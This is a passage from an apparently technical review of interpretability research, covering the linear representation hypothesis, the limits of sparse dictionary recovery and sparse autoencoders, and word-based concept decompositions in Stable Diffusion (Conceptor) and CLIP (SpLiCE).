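These theorems don't explain why pairs should be parallel. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives this parallelism from a simplified model of text. In the model, each possible next word corresponds to a yes or no for every concept, and a context settles some of these and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is about royalty but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

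Their first argument concerns contexts that leave gender open. It assumes that the trained model gives every pair of female and male words the same log-odds in all these contexts, whatever else the context settles. The log-odds are the inner product of the context vector with the difference between the two words' unembeddings. The differences must therefore be identical across pairs, apart from any component orthogonal to all these context vectors. The assumption of equal log-odds holds when the concepts are independent of each other, but it is too strict for real language, where a sentence about nurses and one about kings leave gender open with different odds.

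The second argument doesn't need this condition and uses contexts that do settle gender. After "She is the", the probability of "king" should be almost zero. Pushing it towards zero makes the difference between the unembeddings of "queen" and "king" act as a classifier that separates female contexts from male ones. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, turns this difference towards the direction that separates the contexts by the widest margin. The difference between "woman" and "man" has to separate the same contexts, so it converges to the same direction, and the cosine between the two differences approaches 1.

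In a real model, training also changes the context vectors, and the proof covers only part of the full objective. Jiang and colleagues found linear structure in simulations where they trained everything, even with random dependencies between concepts. They also argue that gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary inner product, although the objective does not require it. That would explain why the ordinary cosine worked better than expected on LLaMA-2.

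### The same geometry in nonsense categories

In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024), Golechha and a co-author tested how much of the geometry depends on meaning by running the code for hierarchies on made-up categories. One category included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories also produced perpendicular vectors and neat polytopes. Emotions did too, and words for joy appeared perpendicular to sadness, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues expanded the critique and obtained similar pictures from random data, including a random, untrained matrix of unembeddings.

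Their explanation is that near-perpendicular vectors should be expected by default. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. The causal inner product strengthens the effect because using it amounts to whitening the unembeddings (transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions), which pushes the words' vectors apart. The polytopes are also to be expected, since any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, and random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never line up.

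Nonsense categories can satisfy the theorem on hierarchies. Suppose the vectors of six words are perpendicular and each has length 1. The child category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent category contains those words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The squared length of the parent's vector is 6 × 1/36 = 1/6. The inner product of the child's and the parent's vectors is 3 × 1/3 × 1/6, which is also 1/6. The parent is therefore perpendicular to the child minus the parent, as the theory predicts for "animal" and "mammal". With word vectors like these, the same result holds whenever the child's words are a subset of the parent's.

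Park replied that the plot of emotions included no estimate of a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' word lists, the cosine was 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference vector (sadness minus joy), so neither pair was perpendicular. Park agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines, and the team added two.

One baseline replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosines moved far from 0. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast mostly trivial. If the child c and the random parent r are perpendicular, then r · (c − r) is minus the squared length of r. If c and r also have equal length, the cosine between r and c − r is −0.71 whether or not the model represents any hierarchy.

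The other baseline is more informative. Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings among the words, and the child-parent relation remained perpendicular, just as in the six-word example. They then estimated each category from its own random 70 per cent of words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines now fell to around −0.2 with shuffled unembeddings but stayed near 0 with the real ones. The drop is about what chance would produce, since averaging over separate samples gives roughly −0.24 for perpendicular word vectors with 100 words in the parent and 50 in the child. The real cosines can stay near 0 only if words for mammals have about the same average inner product with the animal vector as animal words in general, which is not the case for random vectors.

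In the discussion under the post, the critics acknowledged that the new shuffling controls were much better, but they remained concerned about steering if opposite concepts don't point in opposite directions. Two findings still stand. Words in a category share a component that carries over to held-out words, and subcategories share their parent's component. The polytopes add little to this. The near-zero cosines between separable concepts in LLaMA-2 are also weak evidence, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The informative cosines are those that differ from zero, such as the overlap between related languages.

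Later work supports this narrower reading. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchical arrangement from how often words appear near one another. In word2vec vectors, the direction of greatest variation separates the broadest branches of WordNet, and directions with less variation separate finer branches. The same pattern appears in large language models. On this account, the hierarchy doesn't require concept directions to be exactly perpendicular.

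### Why the theorems cover only the last layer

Every proof by Park and colleagues uses the fact that log-odds are an inner product of the context vector with a difference of unembeddings. This holds only after the last layer. An activation in the middle of the network still passes through nonlinear layers, so adding the same vector to two activations can have different effects on the output. A middle layer also has no unembeddings from which to compute Cov(γ)⁻¹. Park and colleagues describe the geometry of the internal layers as an open question.

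Yet most applications are in those layers. According to Lee and colleagues, probes and steering work best around the middle of a network in studies of sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness, in one case at layer 15 of 28. But several of the known non-linear representations come from the last layer. Nobody has explained this mismatch between theory and experiment. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2025. Many of them used it to justify linear methods, but the theorems are not enough to justify a probe in layer 15.

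Relying on unembeddings also limits the concepts to single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "Babe Ruth" and the broader concept "baseball player", which each take several tokens. It instead fits a linear map from the narrower concept's representation at an earlier layer to the broader concept's representation at a later layer.

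### Two proposals for stating the claim

Lee and colleagues propose that a claim should name its model, layer, concept and data, along with a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The concept is linearly represented if some linear function of the activation predicts it with an expected error of at most ε. For example, an experiment could disprove the claim that the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B distinguishes French from Spanish Wikipedia passages with at most 5 per cent errors. Like the Wikipedia test above, this claim concerns the formation of a representation. A claim about the use of a representation, such as the one tested with "Long live the", must also name the intervention, though in the last layer this use consists of a single inner product.

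Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask researchers to state which transformations of the vectors change only the description. None of these transformations may then change whether the claim is true. If all invertible linear maps and shifts are allowed, the dimension of a subspace and whether two subspaces intersect are still meaningful, but ordinary cosines are not, as we saw with the matrix A. If only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling are allowed, cosines are meaningful but lengths are not. Without the rescaling, lengths and reconstruction errors are meaningful too.

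Researchers cannot always choose the transformations freely, because a claim about the model has to hold under any transformation that leaves the model's function unchanged. The proposal also makes explicit that probes and steering vectors transform differently. When activations are transformed by A, steering vectors are also transformed by A, but probes are transformed by the inverse transpose of A, so converting one into the other requires choosing an inner product. Yao and colleagues therefore treat the dispute over nonsense categories as a question about which inner product justifies calling two concepts perpendicular. They concede that the angles in one trained model are facts about that model. But anyone who attributes those angles to something more general must first show that they are stable when the training is repeated.

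## When a sparse decomposition can be recovered

Even if a model's activations are exactly sparse sums of concept directions, it may not be possible to recover the concepts from the activations. When the dictionary of concept directions is known, the task is to find the right coefficients for each activation; otherwise, the directions must be found as well. In both cases, recovery has mathematical limits that hold for any model and depend mainly on the dimension n of the space, the number m of concepts, and the number k of concepts active at once.

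### Interference

The simplest way to measure a concept is to take the inner product of the activation with the concept's direction. If all directions have length 1, the result for concept i is

dᵢ · h = zᵢ + (the sum of zⱼ dᵢ · dⱼ over all other concepts j)

The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. Suppose 20 concepts with random directions are active, each with a coefficient of 1. In 100 dimensions, the overlap dᵢ · dⱼ between two random directions is typically about 1/√100 = 0.1 in size. Overlaps are equally likely to be positive or negative, so 20 of them partly cancel, and their sum is typically about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 in size, compared with a signal of 1. In 2,048 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.022 and the total interference is about 0.1.

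The difference matters when the dictionary is large. Suppose it has 100,000 concepts, and each counts as present if its inner product exceeds 0.5. In 100 dimensions, about 13,000 absent concepts would pass this test on each input, compared with about one in every 50 inputs in 2,048 dimensions.

Some combinations of concepts can cause far more interference than a random one. Among 100,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the 20 that overlap most with a given direction have an average overlap of about 0.084. If exactly those 20 concepts are active, the inner product with the given direction is about 1.7, even though the concept for that direction is absent.

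### Linear representation and linear accessibility

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors aᵢ, one for each concept. Linear accessibility means that each concept also has a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with the activation gives the concept's coefficient in that sum to within an error ε. Garg and colleagues prove that accessibility requires more dimensions than representation, at least if the probes have to work for every combination of up to k concepts. Elhage and colleagues had treated accessibility as a consequence of representation.

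If the decoder may be non-linear, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for exact recovery. This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. One decoder that achieves it is basis pursuit, which picks the exact decomposition with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Basis pursuit does better than separate inner products because it fits all the concepts jointly, so overlaps between active concepts no longer act as noise.

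For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove one bound on how many dimensions are enough and another on how many are necessary. With 20 active concepts out of 100,000, and leaving out all constants, the formulas give:

| Decoder | Order of growth | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, sufficient | k log(m/k) | 170 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 1,140 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | 4,600 |

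These values can be used to compare rates of growth, but not to estimate how many dimensions a model needs. With the constants from the proof and an error of 0.5, the last figure becomes about 74,000. The same caution applies to a calculation by Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. For 100 active concepts out of a million, they get 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, and they point out that a typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

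The proof that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough gives each concept a random direction, which is used both to write and to read it. The interference from k concepts is at most k times the largest overlap, so it is enough to keep every overlap below ε/k. The chance that a given pair exceeds this limit is at most 2 exp(−nε²/2k²). There are about m²/2 pairs, so some choice of directions keeps all of them below the limit once n exceeds 4k² log m / ε². k is squared because overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many dimensions.

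The proof of the lower bound arranges the inner products bᵢ · aⱼ in an m × m table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the others are interference. Since the vectors have only n entries, at most n rows of the table can be linearly independent. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have many linearly independent rows. So if n is too small, every large enough group of concepts contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are so many such pairs that at least one probe receives interference of more than ε/k from each of 2k other concepts. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, and when those k concepts are active together, the error exceeds ε.

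The bound still holds after adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Neither step can reverse the order of two inner products, so neither can separate inputs that the probe failed to separate. A standard sparse autoencoder uses this method to decide whether a direction is active.

However, the factor k² comes from requiring recovery for every combination. For random combinations, interference grows with √k rather than k. With the threshold of 0.5 used above, the expected number of false alarms per input falls below one at about 8k log m dimensions, which is 1,840 in the example. This requirement is proportional to k, as in compressed sensing. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) cites similar results in which simple thresholding finds the right directions on average even when k is of the same order as n. Real text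 probably lies between the random and the worst case, because related concepts tend to occur together and may have overlapping directions.

### Writing directions and reading directions

As with Park and colleagues' two directions for gender, the vector that adds a concept to an activation (its writing vector) can differ from the vector that reads it (its probe). Suppose "cat" has the writing vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. An activation with 2 units of "cat" and 3 of "happy" is (3.8, 2.4). Reading "cat" with its own writing vector gives 3.8 instead of 2. The probe (1, −0.75) gives the correct value, 3.8 − 1.8 = 2, because it is perpendicular to the "happy" vector. Linear accessibility requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' writing vectors, but it does not require the writing vectors to be nearly perpendicular to each other.

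Garg and colleagues give an extreme example of this. They start with nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ, one for each concept. Each concept's writing vector is cᵢ + 3a\* and its probe is cᵢ + 3b\*, where a\* and b\* are the same for all concepts. Any two writing vectors then have a cosine of about 0.9, and each concept's writing vector and probe have a cosine of about 0.1. The interference is still small because a\*, b\* and the cᵢ are all nearly perpendicular to each other.

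These vectors are about 3.2 units long. If all the writing vectors and probes must have a length close to 1, each probe must point in almost the same direction as its writing vector, and the writing vectors for different concepts must be nearly perpendicular. Trained sparse autoencoders often have different directions for the same concept in the encoder, which reads, and the decoder, which writes. On this account a concept can have both directions, though researchers have asked which of the two is the true one.

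### When the coefficients are unique

Suppose two different lists of coefficients, each with at most k non-zero entries, give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and gives the zero vector. So some set of at most 2k directions must be linearly dependent, meaning one is a weighted sum of the others. The size of the smallest dependent set is called the dictionary's spark. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that a spark above 2k guarantees unique coefficients. The "red", "triangle" and "velvet" directions had a spark of 3, so the guarantee covered only activations made of a single concept.

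With noise, directions that are almost linearly dependent can also make the decomposition hard to recover. The usual condition for ruling this out is the restricted isometry property, which requires every weighted sum of up to 2k directions to have nearly the same length as its vector of coefficients. This keeps the activations produced by clearly different sets of k coefficients well separated.

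Nobody can check this for a realistic dictionary, because with 4,096 directions and k = 40 there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 directions to examine. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proposes checking only sets that matter for the data, namely the 80 directions that respond most strongly to each input. In an autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations, each such direction's squared overlaps with the other 79 summed to 0.18 on average, compared with 0.10 for random directions. Directions that respond strongly to the same input therefore interfere with each other more than random ones would.

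The same experiments show that coefficients can be unstable even when the dictionary is fairly stable. Two autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds learned similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.81 between matched pairs. But for a given input, they shared only about 23 of their 40 active directions.

### When the dictionary is unique

If the directions are unknown, they can be unique only up to order and scale. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that a spark above 2k is again sufficient, provided the data contain enough different combinations. One version of the theorem uses k × C(m, k)² specially chosen samples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k concepts out of m. For 100 concepts with three active at a time, that is about 78 billion samples. Fewer are needed if the samples are random.

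Later theorems relax these conditions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) allows noise and shows that some or all of the directions can be recovered even if the spark condition fails or the assumed dictionary is too large. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of concepts is unknown, and identifies the smallest set of concepts that fits.

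In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compare dictionaries that differ in both size and sparsity. They assume that a dictionary of m directions describes every activation exactly, with at most k non-negative coefficients, and that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property. They also assume richness, which means that every set of k concepts occurs, with coefficients varied enough that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains them all.

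Under these assumptions, no equally well-behaved dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than k directions per input. Any such dictionary with the same m and k must be identical to the original, and any with fewer than m directions must use at least 2k of them for some input. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". One word now describes both objects, but describing a tree alone takes two, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

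The proof first uses richness to show that the span of any k original directions lies inside the span of some k′ rival directions, where k′ is the largest number the rival uses for any input. This is impossible if k′ is less than k. If the two dictionaries have the same m and k, these spans coincide, and intersecting two spans that share only one direction isolates that direction. For a rival with fewer directions, the proof links each original direction to the rival directions needed to write it. If k′ were less than 2k, one could pair every original direction with a different rival direction, so the rival would have at least as many directions as the original.

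For typical dictionaries, a second theorem gives a much higher minimum for the number of directions a smaller dictionary would need. In 2,048 dimensions, a dictionary with 10 per cent fewer directions than the original would need at least 206 of them for some input, even if the original never used more than 20.

But the first theorem does not rule out other dictionaries of the same size that are only slightly less sparse. Suppose we replace direction a₁ with a₁ − a₂, rescaled to length 1. Inputs with both concepts still need two directions, but inputs with only the first concept now need two instead of one. The new dictionary uses at most k + 1 directions per input and can still be well-behaved. We can rule it out only by strictly preferring a maximum of k directions to k + 1.

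Peng and colleagues could not check the assumptions directly on real models, so they tested a prediction that follows from them under further conditions on the data. An autoencoder too small to hold all the concepts should still learn the most frequent ones, and larger autoencoders should learn them too. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as 1/i², it ensures only that a dictionary of 10,000 directions contains on the order of 100 true ones.

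Researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on two models that turn whole texts into embeddings. About 70 per cent of the directions in the dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of texts, 26 to 59 per cent of the directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. This supports the idea that some directions do not depend on the training set-up, but a match required a cosine of only 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. The tests also did not cover activations inside a language model.

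### What a one-step encoder misses

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes all the coefficients in one step, by multiplying the activation by a matrix, usually adding a bias, and applying a simple non-linear function such as ReLU. Sparse coding instead solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that no such encoder can find the right coefficients for every sparse activation, even where compressed sensing guarantees that they can be recovered. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap.

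Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show what goes wrong. Each pair has an inner product of −0.5. Using the directions themselves as probes, followed by ReLU, gives:

| True coefficients | Inner products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |

A single concept is recovered correctly. Two equal concepts shrink to half their size, and in the last row the weaker one vanishes. Basis pursuit with non-negative coefficients would recover the concepts correctly in all three rows. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that autoencoders can recover every feature in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two concepts almost never occur together. This is because a concept that occurs alone neither shrinks nor vanishes.

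No other choice of probes would solve the problem for all inputs. When one concept is active alone, the encoder's matrix must produce the right value for that concept and zero or negative values for all the others, so that ReLU removes them. When two concepts are active, their values add up, because multiplication by a matrix is linear. The first concept's value then stays right only if the second contributes exactly zero to it. This holds for every pair, so the matrix would have to separate m concepts perfectly from an activation with fewer than m dimensions, which is impossible.

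This is again a statement about all combinations. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier work had proved that a one-step encoder close to the true dictionary can find the right concepts for most random inputs. How much the gap matters in practice therefore has to be measured. In one of the autoencoders in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the directions the encoder chose overlapped by about 82 per cent with those chosen by a solver that picks all its directions at once and then refits the coefficients. This solver is a shortened form of orthogonal matching pursuit, which normally adds directions one after another, so the figure does not measure how far the encoder falls short of a step-by-step search. With an ordinary dense dictionary, the encoder was about 11,000 times faster than such a search.

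A better encoder does not necessarily give more trustworthy coefficients. When *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* replaced a one-step encoder with a five-step one on Pythia-160M, the squared error fell from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between the active directions of separate runs also fell, from 53 to 38 per cent. On artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues traced most of the failure to the learned dictionary, since even an exact solver cannot correct wrong directions.

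### Assumptions that real activations break

The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues applies only when the dictionary reconstructs activations exactly, which no practical dictionary does. The standard autoencoder on Pythia-160M had a squared error of 0.17 on activations scaled to length 1. Some of that error may come from non-linear structure such as the circular representation of weekdays.

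Learned dictionaries also violate the spark condition, or come close. Most autoencoders allow only positive coefficients, so they often learn a direction and its near-opposite as two separate entries. Two exactly opposite directions are linearly dependent, which reduces the spark to 2. Requiring positive coefficients can sometimes restore uniqueness, but the classical theorems don't cover that constraint.

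Richness is further from reality still. There are about 4 × 10⁸¹ ways to choose 20 concepts out of 100,000, so no body of text could contain them all. Many combinations are also impossible in principle, because a text about a dog is always about an animal. In that case the directions are not unique even with perfect data. If a and d are the directions for "animal" and "dog", then for any λ of 0 or more

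zₐa + z_d d = (zₐ + λz_d)a + z_d(d − λa)

Both sides use the same number of directions and the same "dog" coefficient. The data therefore determine when "dog" is active, but not whether its direction includes the part it shares with "animal". Park and colleagues preferred a dictionary that stores the part not shared with "animal" separately, but that choice improves neither reconstruction nor sparsity.

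## Decomposing concepts into words, tested on images

Researchers can start from named concepts instead of having to discover the directions, and they first did this for image classifiers. In TCAV, a method from 2017, the user picks a concept such as stripes, collects pictures with and without it, and fits a linear classifier that separates the network's activations on the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, called a concept activation vector, represents stripes. TCAV then measures how a small step in that direction changes the network's score for a class such as "zebra".

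Later methods searched for the directions automatically. ACE cuts pictures into segments and groups the segments with similar activations. ICE and CRAFT use matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables, one of directions and one of coefficients. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) uses the same equation to describe several older techniques. In k-means clustering, each activation has a single non-zero coefficient; in principal component analysis (PCA), the directions are perpendicular; and in non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), neither table contains negative numbers.

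TCAV and its successors measure a concept's effect on a predicted class, so they do not apply directly to models that generate pictures. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (Chefer, Lang and colleagues, 2024) presents Conceptor, a method developed for Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text prompts.

### How Conceptor finds the words

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, it receives a compressed picture z mixed with random noise ε,

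z_t = √α_t z + √(1 − α_t) ε

and learns to predict the noise. At small values of the step t, α_t is close to 1 and the picture is almost clean. At the last step, α_t is 0 and only noise remains. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step.

Every prediction the model makes depends on the prompt. The model looks up an embedding for each word or part of a word, then passes these embeddings through CLIP's text encoder. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

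To explain "president", Chefer and colleagues first generate 100 pictures with the prompt "a photo of a president". They then replace the word with an invented one, whose embedding is a weighted sum of existing word embeddings:

w\* = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₅₀w₅₀

A small two-layer network computes each coefficient from the word's embedding, as α = ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁w)), so no coefficient is negative. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, including celebrities, emojis and video games. To speed up training, Chefer and colleagues first cut it to the 5,000 entries most similar to the average training image, as measured by CLIP.

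Training adds noise to the 100 pictures and adjusts the small network, while Stable Diffusion itself stays fixed. The loss has two parts:

L = ‖ε − ε̂‖² + 0.001 × (1 − cos(w\*, w_all))

The vector w_all is the weighted sum over the whole vocabulary, and ε̂ is the noise that Stable Diffusion predicts when w_all replaces "president". The first part therefore rewards a sum that helps denoise pictures of presidents. The second rewards a sum whose direction hardly changes when only the 50 words with the largest coefficients are kept.

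Computing the coefficients with a network matters because it gives similar coefficients to words with similar embeddings. When Chefer and colleagues instead fitted each coefficient separately for 28 professions, the similarity between the new pictures and the originals fell from 87.0 to 78.0 on a scale up to 100. Using 10 words instead of 50 gave a similarity of 82.9, and using 100 words gave 85.6.

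Because fifty words are still too many to explain a single picture, Conceptor removes one word from the sum, generates the picture again from the same starting noise, and compares the result with the original. If the CLIP similarity between the two pictures is above 95, the word stays out. Conceptor repeats this until it can't remove any more words. This left "twisted" and "gecko" for one picture of a snake, and "pepper" and "fingers" for one of sweet peppers. Since each removal depends on the words still present, trying the words in a different order could leave a different set.

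### Crane, president and painter

The word "crane" can mean a machine or a bird. When Chefer and colleagues lowered the coefficient of "stork" for a picture of a construction crane, the structure of the machine changed. They conclude that the model uses both meanings at once, taking the appearance from the machine and the shape from the bird. Arora and colleagues similarly found that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is close to a weighted average of its senses, although Chefer and colleagues' evidence comes from pictures.

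For "president", the words with large coefficients include Obama, Trump, Biden, Nixon and Lincoln. Removing "Trump" from the sum for one picture left a president who resembled Obama. Chefer and colleagues found similar lists of names for composers, rappers and basketball players, and they infer that the model represents some concepts by mixing famous examples. When they repeated the analysis on an older version of Stable Diffusion with a different text encoder, the list for "president" again contained many American presidents.

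For "painter", the main words were "Monet", "Picasso" and "Impressionism". Chefer and colleagues generated 100 new pictures of painters and decomposed each one, and 67 of the decompositions contained at least one famous artist's name. Removing the names completely changed the painting in the picture or made it disappear.

### Tests of the decompositions

Chefer and colleagues required that people understand the words, that the sum reproduce the concept's pictures, and that repeated runs give the same words. They tested 188 concepts: 10 common objects and animals, 28 professions, 10 emotions, 10 actions, 30 elaborate prompts such as "medieval village life", and 100 random entries from a database of general knowledge.

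For each concept, they generated 100 pictures from the original prompt and 100 from the new embedding with the same starting noise. CLIP similarity and LPIPS compare the pictures in pairs, while FID compares the statistics of two whole collections:

| Method | CLIP similarity (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID over the whole set (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 sentence | 78.7 | 0.57 | 23.7 |
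| PEZ | 79.1 | 0.56 | 18.2 |
| NMF | 80.0 | 0.53 | 21.6 |
| k-means | 82.5 | 0.53 | 21.3 |
| PCA | 83.0 | 0.53 | 19.8 |
| Conceptor | 86.2 | 0.44 | 9.8 |

BLIP-2 is a captioning model, and PEZ searches for a prompt of existing words that reproduces a set of images. The other three baselines decompose activations inside the denoising network into 50 components. Conceptor scores best on all three measures. Its FID is close to 7.1, the FID between two sets of images that Stable Diffusion generated from the original prompts.

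The lead in CLIP similarity is harder to interpret than the lead in FID. Chefer and colleagues checked the small network every 50 training steps and kept the version with the highest CLIP similarity on separate validation images, so they selected it using one of the measures they later used to compare the methods. CLIP similarity also varies widely across concepts, with a standard deviation of about 8 points for both Conceptor and PCA.

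In a study of eight of the concepts, human raters saw six pictures and three descriptions per concept, and chose the description that best captured all the features in the pictures. Of 160 responses, 70 per cent favoured Conceptor, 26.9 per cent BLIP-2 and 3.1 per cent PEZ. PEZ's low score is unsurprising, since its words for "rapper" included "sturridge" and "noneeminem". BLIP-2 gave "man, hat, shirt", which is accurate but omits much that Conceptor's longer list covers. The raters' preference is evidence of semantic interpretability, because they judged whether the words fit the pictures, but they could not judge how the model produces the pictures.

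To test robustness, Chefer and colleagues repeated the procedure with two more sets of training pictures and new random starting values. On average, 8.0 of the ten strongest words and 29.0 of all 50 appeared again for concrete concepts, compared with 7.2 and 25.7 for abstract ones. The strongest words are therefore fairly stable, but almost half of an abstract concept's words depend on the run. Chefer and colleagues say the small network and the sparsity loss single out one of the many combinations of words that can produce the same w\*. These constraints could make the runs agree even if the model does not combine those words.

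### What matching pictures can show

The general equation decomposes a given vector h, but Conceptor has no such h. It doesn't try to reproduce the embedding of "president", and the sum it finds is a different vector. Chefer and colleagues show this in a test on new pictures, where w\* predicted the added noise better than the concept's own word did. A freely optimised vector with no decomposition into words did better still, so predicting the noise well is not evidence that a vector consists of words.

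The tests compare the outputs of a long computation. The sum is linear in the word embeddings, but the text encoder and the denoising network that follow are non-linear. A non-linear function can produce the same output from two different inputs for different reasons. For example, squaring turns both 2 and −2 into 4, but a decomposition of −2 does not explain how the function handles 2. Similarly, the new embedding can work in place of "president" in a prompt even if the model does not combine Obama and Trump when it processes the actual word.

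The removal experiments have the same limit. When Chefer and colleagues remove "Monet" from the sum, the picture changes, but they are editing a prompt they built, and the original prompt, "a photo of a painter", contains no "Monet". To show that the model relies on Monet when given the original prompt, they would have to find a trace of Monet in the activations that prompt produces and change the picture by removing it. The result is still suggestive, because Conceptor had thousands of other words to choose from and repeatedly needed artists' names to reproduce the paintings.

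Because the encoder is non-linear, a word's effect can depend on the rest of the sum. The word "link" on its own produces Link, a video game character, but raising its coefficient in the sum for a picture of a bridge adds a solid connection between the two sides. A coefficient therefore cannot be read as the amount of the concept that the word normally names.

This matters most for conclusions that nobody can check against the pictures. Chefer and colleagues report that the words for "journalist" include "Jews", which they count as a bias that is not necessarily visible. But if a word has no visible effect, the pictures provide no independent evidence for the association. The word may be in the sum to offset the effect of other words. When a bias is visible, the method can help reduce it. Lowering the coefficients of "wife", "girl" and similar words in the sum for "secretary" produced a more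 balanced set of pictures and left other features in place.

### SpLiCE: decomposing a given embedding

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, start from the embedding that CLIP's image encoder computes for a picture. The dictionary consists of embeddings from CLIP's text encoder, so the picture and the words are compared after both encoders' non-linear processing. The vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, with near-duplicates removed.

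Although CLIP's training brings pictures and captions together, their embeddings occupy two separate cones in the space, a mismatch known as the modality gap. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average word embedding from every word embedding, then rescales all of them to length 1. If z is the resulting image vector and the columns of C are the word vectors, SpLiCE chooses the coefficients w that minimise

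‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with no coefficient below 0

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients. Standard solvers find the minimum, so the method needs no training. A larger λ gives fewer concepts, and Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 per picture.

At the formula's minimum, every word with a positive coefficient has an inner product of exactly λ with the remainder z − Cw, and every other word has an inner product of at most λ. The formula also makes the coefficients too small. If one word vector equals z, its coefficient is 1 − λ instead of 1, which is 0.75 for λ = 0.25, a typical value in the experiments. SpLiCE corrects the overall length by rescaling the sum, but a large remainder can persist if no word has an inner product above λ with it.

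Bhalla and colleagues forbid negative coefficients because few concepts have a meaningful negative. "Tiger", for example, has no obvious opposite. Even real antonyms do not point in opposite directions in CLIP. Their average cosine similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it. A word and the same word with "not" in front still had a cosine similarity of 0.61 after centring.

### The linearity check and the cost in accuracy

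SpLiCE would be exact if four conditions held: each picture contains few concepts, CLIP's embedding of the picture depends only on those concepts, the embedding is linear in them, and the image and text encoders represent concepts in the same way. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that these conditions hold exactly, but they tested linearity. They placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right, then fitted the embedding of the combined image as a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. For pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the real embedding was 0.76. For two joined captions, the cosine similarity was 0.88.

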